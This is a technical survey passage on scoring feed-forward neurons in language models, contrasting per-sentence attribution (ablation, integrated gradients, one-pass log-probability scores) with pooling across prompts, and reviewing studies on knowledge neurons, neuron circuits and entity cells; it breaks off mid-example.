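# Per-example and generalising neuron attribution in language models

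## How a neuron is scored, on one sentence or on many

Neuron attribution methods score each neuron in a neural network by how much it contributes to a chosen output. In a language model, the output is usually the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word), such as "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is". Researchers use the scores to pick a handful of neurons, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, to inspect, switch off or edit. Some want to know how a model recalls a fact, while others want to weaken a biased or hateful association.

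Many of these methods score a neuron on one sentence at a time, although the researcher usually wants to learn about a fact or concept that many sentences can express. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call these methods local and warn that their results may not reflect what the neuron does over a large corpus. They call methods that gather statistics over a set of examples global. Researchers disagree about how to respond to this gap. Some pool the scores from several prompts, some accept that neurons are specific to the wording of a sentence, and others start the search from a single direction in the model's activation space that stands for the concept.

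### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

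The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the block's output as a sum over its hidden units:

feed-forward output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + b, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

The vector h is the block's input, kᵢ and vᵢ are learned vectors, b is a constant, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one term of the sum, the product of an input-dependent activation aᵢ and a fixed output vector vᵢ. More recent work, such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), starts from the same sum. Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of the output of any component, including attention heads.

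Geva and colleagues studied a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons and left the rest at zero. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that a layer's summed output ranked highest was not the top token of any single neuron in that layer, so one neuron rarely determines a prediction by itself.

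Because vᵢ is fixed, a neuron can push the residual stream only along one line. The strength of the push can change from one sentence to another, and so can how later layers process it. A neuron whose activation is zero on one sentence adds nothing there, even if it matters a lot on another. The activation also varies across token positions within a sentence. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each position as a separate unit and counts 2.7 billion such units for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

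### Ablation and its cheaper substitutes

Suppose a neuron has activation a on a sentence x. Let F(t) be the chosen output, such as the probability of the right token, when a researcher sets that activation to t and runs the rest of the model as usual. The model's ordinary output is then F(a).

Ablation switches the neuron off and records the loss:

ablation score = F(a) − F(0)

A positive score means the neuron supported the output, and a negative score means it worked against it. The measurement is direct but slow, since it requires a separate run of the model for each neuron on each sentence. BERT-base, a small model from 2018 with 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons each, would require 36,864 runs for a single sentence.

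Instead of setting a neuron's activation to zero, Kramár and colleagues use activation patching, which replaces it with the neuron's activation on a reference prompt. They run the model on a prompt pairing Barcelona with Spain and insert activations from one pairing Beijing with China. Zeroing measures everything the neuron contributes on the sentence, while patching measures only what it contributes to the difference between the two prompts. A neuron that promotes country names in general could therefore score high under zeroing and near zero under patching.

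Ablation can also understate a neuron's contribution. Kramár and colleagues point out that later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one. Two neurons that do the same job may each seem unimportant when ablated alone. Ablating them together would reveal their importance, but finding the best group means trying every combination, which Sajjad and colleagues note is an NP-hard problem (no efficient general solution is known).

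Gradient times activation replaces the many runs with a straight-line estimate. It takes the slope of the output at the neuron's actual activation and extrapolates down to zero:

gradient times activation = a · F′(a)

This is the first-order Taylor approximation to the ablation score. The patching version replaces a with the difference between the two activations, and it estimates the scores of all neurons at once using two forward passes and one backward pass.

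Gradient times activation fails as an estimate where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0, although setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

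Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a baseline to the actual value. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to single feed-forward neurons in BERT, with zero as the baseline, to find what they call knowledge neurons, those that express a particular fact:

integrated gradients = a · ∫₀¹ F′(αa) dα

A computer approximates the integral by a sum over m evenly spaced steps, and Dai and colleagues took m = 20:

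(a/m) · [F′(a/m) + F′(2a/m) + … + F′(a)]

In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral gives 2 × ½ = 1, the correct value. Approximating the integral with a 20-step sum gives 0.9 if the slope at the kink is counted as zero.

When only one neuron's activation varies, as in the formula of Dai and colleagues, the integral equals F(a) − F(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrated gradients then gives the same score as zero ablation, apart from the error in approximating the integral with a sum. The original method scales all the inputs together. Applied this way to a layer, it scores every neuron at once, and the scores add up to the change in output when the whole layer goes from its baseline to its actual values, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But each neuron's gradient then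 also depends on how far the other neurons have been scaled, so its score can differ from the effect of ablating it alone.

The activation alone is a poor substitute for any of these, because a unit can be highly active on an input and still contribute little to the answer. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) compared gradients and activations as ways to rank units in VGG16, an image classifier. They kept only the highest-ranked units of one layer and used the reduced model as a detector for a single class. For chainsaws, the full model found 14% of the images, while the detector found 71% with units ranked by gradient and 21% with units ranked by activation.

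### Averaging over sentences

Write S(n, x) for the score of neuron n on sentence x, by whichever of these methods. This is the per-example score. The pooled score is its mean over a distribution D of sentences, which a researcher estimates from a sample of N of them:

pooled score of n = average of S(n, x) over x drawn from D ≈ [S(n, x₁) + … + S(n, x_N)] / N

Kramár and colleagues define a component's effect in this form, and treat a single prompt pair as the special case in which D puts all its weight on that pair. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses the same form for connections between components in its study of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. It treats the per-input score as a random variable and the pooled score as its expected value, so a score from one input is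 a sample of size one.

Leino and colleagues had made the distribution of inputs an explicit part of the definition some years earlier. Their influence measure is the gradient of the output with respect to a unit, averaged over a "distribution of interest" that the researcher picks. If the distribution is a single image, the measure is the ordinary gradient on that image. If it is all images of cats, the measure identifies which units matter for that class, and if it is the whole dataset, which units matter in general. They prove that no other measure satisfies a short set of axioms. One axiom makes influence linear in the distribution, which means that the score over a mixture of inputs is the weighted mean of the scores over its parts, so rare inputs count for little. The measure does not multiply the gradient by the activation, so it describes how sensitive the output is to a unit, not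 how much the unit contributed.

Another choice of distribution, uniform over scaled-down copies of one input on the line between that input and a baseline, gives a measure close to integrated gradients. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applied the framework to a language model using this distribution. Integrated gradients is therefore already an average, but over weakened versions of one sentence. It remains a per-example method however many steps the sum has, because extra steps add no information about other sentences.

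Leino and colleagues also made an early comparison of individual and pooled rankings. They ranked 4,096 units of a late VGG16 layer by influence, once for each image separately and once by the mean over the image's class. They then set the units to zero in order, starting with the highest ranked, and measured how the score for the predicted class fell. The two rankings did almost equally well. When they ranked input pixels in the same two ways, using integrated gradients, the individual ranking was clearly better. This supports pooling over internal units, at least in a late layer of an image classifier with well-marked classes. The comparison doesn't show whether the same holds for sentences that express one fact in different words.

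A small example shows what each way of choosing does. Three neurons have these scores on two sentences that express the same fact:

| Neuron | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who sees only sentence 1 picks A, which does nothing on sentence 2, while one who sees only sentence 2 picks C. All three neurons have a mean score of 1, because one large contribution can produce the same mean as several moderate ones. To favour B, the score must also account for consistency, for instance by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar rule for circuits, which penalises components whose scores vary widely across the data.

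The right neuron depends on the purpose. A is the correct choice for explaining the output on sentence 1, and B is second best. Over a larger sample, A's mean score would be lower. A neuron that scores 2 on one sentence in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a pooled score of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues saw such neurons, which responded only to one name, and say that losing them in the average may or may not be desirable.

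The ranking also depends on how the average treats positive and negative scores. A neuron that scores +2 on one sentence and −2 on the other has a mean of zero. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values in their fast estimate so that opposite effects do not cancel. By that rule, this neuron would average 2 and rank above A, B and C. A researcher looking for neurons that support a fact would not want it ranked first.

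### Testing whether a selection carries over

One test is to select neurons separately for sentence 1 and sentence 2 and measure how much the two sets overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the example, keeping only the top neuron for each sentence gives {A} and {C}, with an index of 0. Keeping the top two gives {A, B} and {B, C}, with an index of 1/3. The index depends on the cutoff, and a neuron just above the cutoff counts as much as the strongest.

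A high overlap between the neurons selected for two wordings of a fact can also mean little, because some neurons are active on almost everything. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone, about four for each fact, two facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them on average. Two random draws of 10 neurons from BERT-base would share only about 0.003 of a neuron on average, so almost any overlap beats chance. The overlap between two wordings therefore needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated facts.

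The other test, cross-ablation, measures effects. Select neurons on sentence 1, switch them off while the model reads sentence 2, and record how far the output drops. If the scores in the example are exact ablation scores, the drops are these:

| How the neuron was chosen | Drop on sentence 1 | Drop on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From sentence 1 alone (A) | 2 | 0 |
| From sentence 2 alone (C) | 0 | 2 |
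| Mean minus standard deviation (B) | 1 | 1 |

The two tests can disagree. If several neurons in the model do the same work, two sets with no neuron in common may each damage both sentences. Overlap would then be zero even though either selection carries over to the other sentence.

A drop on sentence 2, or the lack of one, is hard to interpret without some further measurements:

- The effect on the source sentence itself. If ablating the neurons barely changes the output on the sentence that supplied them, a small effect elsewhere says nothing about generalisation.
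- The effect of random neurons, equal in number and preferably from the same layers. Switching off ten neurons in an early layer may disturb a model whatever the neurons are.
- The effect on unrelated text. This is the check on specificity.
- The effect on held-out sentences, which played no part in the selection. B had the benefit of both sentences in the example, and A and C of one each, so a fair comparison needs a third.

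The unrelated text matters most when a method seems to generalise well. The example could also include a neuron G that scores 3 on every text, including both sentences, because the model cannot produce a sensible next token without it. G would then rank first on each sentence, by the mean, and by the mean minus the standard deviation. The two selections would overlap completely and the ablation would transfer in full, even though G has no special connection with the fact.

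Held-out sentences guard against an ordinary statistical effect. The neuron with the highest score on one sentence ranks first partly because that sentence suited it, so its score will tend to be lower on the next one, even if both come from the same distribution. Selecting neurons on a pool of sentences has the same problem, though less as the pool grows, and the drop can be measured only on sentences outside the pool.

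### What a failure on other sentences can mean

Suppose that neurons chosen on sentence 1 turn out to be missing from the selection for sentence 2, or to have no effect there. It helps to split the score into parts:

S(n, x) = average effect of n + what is special about n on x + error of the scoring method

The last term is noise in the measurement. For instance, gradient times activation may overrate A on sentence 1 and underrate it on sentence 2 when its true effect is 1 on both. Averaging over sentences reduces such errors as long as they do not all have the same sign, and running the exact ablation removes them. Low overlap together with good cross-ablation suggests this noise, although interchangeable neurons would produce the same pattern.

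The middle term is a real difference. The model may use A for one wording and C for the other, in which case exact ablation of A will show a large drop on the source sentence and none on the second. More data makes the average more precise but does not give A an effect on the second sentence. Méloux and colleagues call these two components estimator variance and intrinsic variance. They regard estimator variance as an engineering problem, while high intrinsic variance would suggest limits to how universal any particular mechanism is.

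Alternatively, the method may never have found an important neuron. In that case, ablating the neuron it chose hardly changes the output on the source sentence or on the others, and a table that shows only the others looks like evidence of overfitting. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025), which argues for a single global concept direction, reports results on the source sentences. For several of the per-example methods it compares, the right token still ranks first on those sentences after the ablation.

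## The case for scoring single sentences and pooling the results

A per-example score can be correct for its own sentence even if the neuron has no effect on the next one. If switching a neuron off lowers the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is", the neuron contributed to that output. But one sentence is not enough evidence to call it a neuron for that fact. To support that claim, a researcher can pool scores over several prompts before selecting neurons, or test the selected neurons on new prompts.

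Scoring every neuron on every sentence also lets a researcher decide later how to use the scores. The researcher can average them, count how often a neuron scores well, or compare one group of sentences with another. Storing only the average would rule out the other two analyses, because the separate scores can't be recovered from it.

### A vote across prompts

Dai and colleagues pooled their scores from the start when they looked for knowledge neurons in BERT. They wrote each fact as a head, a relation and a tail (Ireland, capital, Dublin), then used expert-written templates from the ParaRel dataset to turn it into prompts with a blank in place of the tail. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so they scored only the neurons at the blank's position. After dropping relations with fewer than four templates, they had 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, and 253,448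 prompts for 27,738 facts.

For each fact, they proceeded as follows:

1. Produce several diverse prompts that express the fact. For membership of an organisation, the templates include "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]".
2. Score the neurons on each prompt separately by integrated gradients, with the probability of the correct answer as the output.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
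4. Across prompts, keep only the neurons that survived step 3 on more than a set share of them. The share starts at 70%. For each relation, they raised or lowered it by 5 percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five.

They call the last step refinement. In their view, the neurons that remain after filtering on a single prompt include "false positives", which express syntactic or lexical information in the sentence rather than the fact. They hypothesise that all prompts for a fact share the true positives but not the false positives, as long as the prompts are diverse enough.

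Suppose a fact has nine prompts and the filter keeps only neurons that survive on more than 70% of them, which means at least seven. If survival on each prompt is independent of the others, a false positive with a 30% chance of surviving on any one prompt would pass only about 0.4% of the time, while a true positive with a 90% chance would pass about 95% of the time.

Real prompts are less independent than this. Templates for the same relation often share words, and a neuron that responds to the word "capital" would survive on every template that contains it. Adding more templates of the same kind would not remove it. The vote also excludes neurons that the model uses for only some wordings. A neuron that is essential on four of nine prompts and idle on the other five fails. If BERT used different neurons for different wordings, the procedure would return only the neurons common to them,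 possibly none, and the final list would not show that any others existed.

Later work has challenged the hypothesis that all prompts for a fact share the same neurons. Researchers have found low overlap between the neurons selected for rewordings of a fact, and *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters can encode the same fact depending on the task format.

Voting also ignores how large the scores are once they pass the threshold. It rejects a neuron that scores 0.19 of the maximum on all nine prompts but keeps one that scores 0.21 on seven prompts and zero on the other two. Ranking by the mean would put the first neuron ahead, at 0.19 against 0.16. But a few prompts with large scores can dominate a plain average, and measuring each score against the highest one on the same prompt prevents this.

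### What the selected neurons do

The procedure gave Dai and colleagues 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Because they tuned the share to yield between two and five, this number says little about how many neurons BERT uses to recall a fact. The overlap between facts and the effects of changing the neurons are more informative. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the neuron's activation in place of its integrated-gradients score:

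| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative to the original probability, so a fall of 29.03% would take an answer from 0.50 to about 0.35. The same vote selected the neurons in both columns, yet the activation-based neurons had almost no effect. A neuron that is active on nearly every text wins any vote based on activation. Pooling therefore helps only if the score for each sentence measures the right thing.

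The overlap figures compare different facts, so they are evidence about how specific the selected neurons are to each fact. Two facts with different relations share almost no neurons under integrated gradients, while two with the same relation share about 30%. This suggests that some of the selected neurons serve the relation, or the kind of answer it calls for, rather than the individual fact. Neither figure measures whether the method would select the same neurons for two wordings of one fact.

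The suppression test doesn't settle that question either. Dai and colleagues mention no held-out prompts, so the 29.03% fall was apparently measured on the same prompts used to select the neurons. It still goes beyond a per-example result, because the same four or so neurons were suppressed for every wording of a fact. A researcher could test whether the effect extends to new wordings by selecting neurons by vote across six of a fact's prompts and suppressing them on the remaining three.

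They did try unseen wordings in another test. For each fact, they used the Bing search engine to collect up to ten texts that contained both the head and the tail, 210,217 in total, and masked the tail. As a control, they collected 266,020 texts selected only for containing the head and masked random words in them. A second control used randomly sampled prompts. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the texts with both the head and the tail, 0.019 on those selected for the head alone and −0.018 on the random prompts. For neurons selected by activation, the averages were 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244, so their activation hardly differed between the groups.

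This is evidence that the neurons respond to more than the ParaRel templates. Since a neuron's output vector is fixed, an active neuron also pushes the residual stream in the same direction on new text as on the original prompts. But Dai and colleagues only measured activation on the web text and did not suppress the neurons, so the test doesn't show whether BERT depends on them there to produce the answer.

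The control texts also differ from the others in more than one way. Their blank can stand for any word, while the blank in the other texts stands for the answer, which for capitals is always a city. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would therefore separate the two groups even if it had no connection to Ireland. A closer control would mask a different city in a text about Ireland.

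Some of the paper's examples suggest a narrower response. The neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland had average activations of 6.36 and 5.77 on two texts that state this fact, but only 1.27 and −0.30 on two that mention both places without stating it. The paper gives such examples for three facts. The peaks are far above the overall average of 0.485, which means that the neurons barely activated on many texts that contained both entities. Perhaps those texts did not express the fact, or perhaps they expressed it in words to which the neurons don't respond, but we can't tell which from the average.

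Dai and colleagues then used the same scores to select neurons at two other levels, which illustrates why the separate scores are worth keeping. To erase a whole relation, they pooled a second time, over facts. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of the relation's facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. For place of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on the relation's own prompts and from 120.3 to 121.6 on other relations. Across the four relations they tried, perplexity rose by 36.7% to 141.2% on the erased relation and by 1.1% to 10.1% on the others.

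To change a single fact, they instead kept only the neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. They subtracted the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents the word) from those neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding. BERT dropped the old answer in 48.5% of cases and ranked the new one first in 34.4%. When they made the same edit to randomly chosen neurons, the rates were 4.7% and 0%. Success in a third of cases is modest, but the contrast with random neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters.

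*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses the method to find neurons that hold knowledge about social bias, which it then strengthens. However, *Darkness Visible* (2026) disputes the original interpretation and argues that knowledge neurons route information without storing facts.

### A score that needs one forward pass

Integrated gradients needs many passes through the model. Dai and colleagues spent an average of 13.3 seconds on a fact with nine prompts in BERT-base. Llama-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, almost ten times as many. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that requires only one forward pass per sentence:

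score of neuron i for token w = log p(w | r + aᵢvᵢ) − log p(w | r)

Here r is the residual stream at the last position, just before the feed-forward block adds its output, and aᵢvᵢ is what the neuron adds to it. The term p(w | x) is the probability of w if the model converted x into a prediction without running the layers that follow. The score therefore measures only how much a neuron directly raises the probability of the answer. It misses neurons that work by activating later ones. Yu and Ananiadou call such neurons query neurons and use a separate score for them, based on how well a neuron's output matches the input vector of the neuron it might activate.

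A neuron that behaves the same way every time can still get different scores, because the score also depends on r, which varies with the rest of the sentence. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, as in the paper's own example. In one sentence, r gives them logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a neuron adds 3, 1, 1 and 1. The first token's probability rises from 3% to 20%, and the neuron scores 1.81. In a second sentence, r gives logits of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the neuron adds the same amounts. The probability rises from 64% to 93%, but the neuron scores only 0.37 because other components had already made the token likely. Averaging the raw scores over these sentences gives the first about five times the weight of the second.

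The logarithm matters because it affects which layers the selected neurons come from. Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector that enters Llama-7B to the one that leaves its last layer and computed the answer's probability at each step. The log probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, and the plain probability did so over the last 20. So scoring neurons by the rise in plain probability selected them only from layers 23 to 31, while using the log probability also selected some from layer 17 onwards.

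They compared the score with seven others on questions from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept the sentences on which the right token was already among the model's top ten and ahead of other words of its type, 1,350 for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence and each method, they picked the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons, set their parameters to zero and ran the sentence again. The average probability of the right token afterwards was:

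| Neurons selected by | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation times inverse rank of the right token | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Inverse rank of the right token | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
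| Activation times length of the output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The rank in the table is the right token's position when the vocabulary is ranked using only the neuron's output vector. Log-probability increase did best in both models, though only by a small margin. Removing the most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely, which is consistent with the poor results for activation in BERT. All eight methods need only a single pass and little compute. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their method with integrated gradients or exact ablation, which they list as a limitation of the study.

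There is strong evidence that about 300 neurons, chosen for a given sentence, account for nearly all of a model's prediction in that sentence. Removing the top 100 feed-forward neurons and the top 200 attention neurons (similar units inside the attention heads) for each sentence lowered the right token's probability by more than 99% in both models. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14%.

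They never removed the neurons chosen on one sentence while the model read another. The closest evidence they give is a count of neurons that rank in the top 300 on more than half of the sentences with a given type of answer. In Llama-7B, they found 13 such neurons for languages and 95 for months. On average, 14.1% of the 300 were shared in this way in Llama-7B and 27.6% in GPT2-large. These sentences ask about different facts, so the count is little evidence of how many neurons different wordings of one fact share. They also did not test what the shared neurons do by themselves.

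They came closer to testing transfer with whole attention heads. They removed the top 1% of heads for each type of answer. In Llama-7B, this reduced the probability of answers of the same type by 48.2% on average, and that of unrelated types by 8.7%. A selection pooled over many questions can therefore be specific to a type of answer, at least for these larger components. Kavuri and colleagues later used the neuron score as one of the per-example baselines for NEAT.

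### From one prompt to ten million tokens

A researcher can also start from a single prompt and test later whether the findings generalise. A team at an interpretability hackathon did this to study how GPT-2 Large predicts "an" instead of "a", which it must output before the word that follows. The team had trouble finding a prompt on which "an" was the top prediction, and settled on a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64% after this text, but gave "a" a higher probability than "an" when "lemon" replaced "apple".

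The team ran the lemon prompt, replacing one layer's activations at a time with those from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the gap between the logits of "an" and "a" each replacement recovered. The two feed-forward layers that stood out were layer 0, which matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, and layer 31. The team then patched layer 31's neurons one by one. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the gap, slightly more than the 49% recovered by patching the whole layer.

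The team acknowledged that this result concerns one pair of prompts, so it ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and compared the neuron's activation with the model's predictions. "An" was the top prediction more often as the activation rose, and always at the highest activations. The team also inspected the neuron's output vector, which does not depend on the prompt. Its dot product with the embedding of "an" was far larger than that of any other neuron in the model, so neuron 892 makes "an" more likely wherever it is active.

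A neuron could fail the check on a wide dataset. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a "though" neuron from its output vector, but its activation was related to that prediction in a much messier way, partly because the neuron also promotes "however". Testing on one prompt that ended in "though" might never have revealed this.

The team did not switch neuron 892 off across the dataset, so the wide check shows that its activation predicts "an" but not how often the model depends on it. Several other neurons also promote the token, and the model may rely on those in other texts. "An" is also an easy case, because a researcher can compare a neuron's output vector directly with the embedding of a token. No single embedding represents the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and a neuron that promotes "Dublin" may also do so in sentences about James Joyce.

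### Circuits selected per dataset and per prompt

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both routes in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study of how many neurons it takes to account for a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that neurons were too tangled for this kind of analysis and had trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to extract cleaner units. The neuron circuit was about as small as those built from autoencoder units.

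Arora and colleagues selected these agreement circuits separately for each dataset. The benchmark has four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have", not "has". Each example is paired with one whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. For each pattern, they scored every neuron on 300 such pairs, averaged the scores and took the neurons with the highest averages. They then tested the circuit on 40 pairs not used for selection.

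Two measures compare the circuit with the full model. Let m be the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

For "circuit alone", they set every neuron outside the circuit to its mean activation over a dataset, and for "nothing" they did this to all neurons. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so it is ideally 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both ideal values on the held-out pairs, averaged over the four patterns.

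These figures come from a scoring method called RelP, used in place of integrated gradients. RelP runs the model normally on a sentence, then replaces each nonlinearity with multiplication by a constant, the factor by which it scaled its input on that sentence. In the simplified model, activation times gradient can replace integrated gradients because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. However, Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If f(x) = (gx)(ux), then x · f′(x) = 2gux², twice the value of f(x), so RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication. RelP takes one backward pass where integrated gradients took ten, and it produced smaller circuits of the same quality.

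The held-out test guards against choosing neurons that merely suited the 300 training pairs. It is weaker evidence about new wordings, because the 40 test pairs follow the same sentence pattern. The circuits would not apply directly to a sentence with a different structure, where the subject may be at another position. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two different token positions as two separate units. Some individual neurons do seem to respond more broadly. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, one of the highest scorers at the subject noun, also fires on plural nouns in Russian, but this evidence comes from reading the texts that activate it most, not from an ablation.

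A second experiment traced a separate circuit for each of 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for Dallas had 257 neurons. Twenty-three with particularly clear descriptions were sorted into six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital". Multiplying the activations in a group by a constant changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

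They took the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, and scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. Although the neuron came from a single question about Dallas, scaling it switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". However, all 50 questions follow the same sentence pattern as the Dallas question, so the result again covers new facts but not new wordings.

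Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand before analysing these circuits. These neurons were always active and had appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, so any vote would have selected them and any average would have ranked them high. The paired sentences in the agreement experiment guard against such neurons because, as with activation patching, a neuron with the same activation on both sentences scores zero. The same neuron receives full credit when the baseline is zero, as in the capitals experiment.

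Some of the other experiments used a pooling rule that would also deal with the problem. Each example gets a label, such as whether the answer to an addition ends in 7. The rule then computes the probability that a neuron's attribution score is higher on a random example with the label than on a random one without it. A neuron that scores the same on every example gets 0.5, the value for chance, however large its scores are. This rule needs a separate score for each sentence, so it could not work from an average over all of them.

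A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the sorting into groups. It traces each prompt separately and records how much each input token contributed to the activation of each neuron in the circuit, and how much that neuron contributed to each candidate output. It then measures how similar two neurons are in both respects on each prompt, averages the similarity over the prompts where both are in the circuit, and groups neurons by that average. Pooling in this way shows which neurons play similar roles when they appear in the circuit, but not how often they appear. Two neurons that appear together on one prompt out of fifty can count as just as similar as two that appear together on all fifty.

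### Neurons that stay stable across prompts

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test on new wordings. They looked for "entity cells", their term for neurons that stand for a person or place. They kept the entity the same and varied what the prompt was about, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", rather than rewording one fact. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

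They ranked neurons by activation, which had failed as a guide in BERT and Llama-7B, but they first compared each neuron with its own normal behaviour. They measured its mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts and expressed every activation as a number z of standard deviations from that mean. This removes the advantage of neurons that are active on everything. They then scored each neuron for consistency:

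stability score = (mean of z over the entity's prompts)² / (standard deviation of z over those prompts)

A neuron with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 18, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores 6. The rule can score steady neurons with small responses too highly. A neuron with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 25, the highest of the three.

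Yona and colleagues picked the top-ranked neuron for each of 200 popular entities and tested it on questions from PopQA, a dataset that played no part in the ranking and used a different format. They multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number, a harsher intervention than setting it to zero. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced their measure of what the model recalled about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, intervening on 131 of the 200 neurons substantially reduced recall about the neuron's own entity without destabilising the model.

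They also tried the reverse, replacing the entity's name in a question with "X" and activating the entity's neuron at that position. Among questions the model could answer when given the name, it had a right answer in its top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron. These questions cover only the 131 entities that had passed the first test, and the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they say may make the result optimistic.

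So neurons selected by pooling over one set of prompts can have specific effects on questions in another form. But the selection failed for about a third of the entities, and all of them were popular ones. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues also found candidate neurons in the early layers of six other models, but suppressing or activating those neurons had weaker and less consistent effects.

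## The case that neurons belong to the wording and not to the fact

Pooling over prompts works only if different wordings of a fact share some neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in three language models and concluded that most facts in the newest model do not meet this condition. They call the usual view, that a fact is stored in a small, fixed set of neurons, the knowledge localization assumption. They propose replacing it with query localization, the view that the neurons depend on the particular question and that the attention blocks select them each time the model processes one.

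### Measuring the overlap between rewordings

The study covers 27,610 facts from ParaRel in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each rewording of a fact, Chen and colleagues selected the neurons whose attribution score passed a threshold. They then computed a consistency score for the fact:

consistency score = number of neurons selected on more than one rewording / number selected on at least one

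Suppose three rewordings select these neurons:

- "The capital of Ireland is": 1, 2, 3, 4
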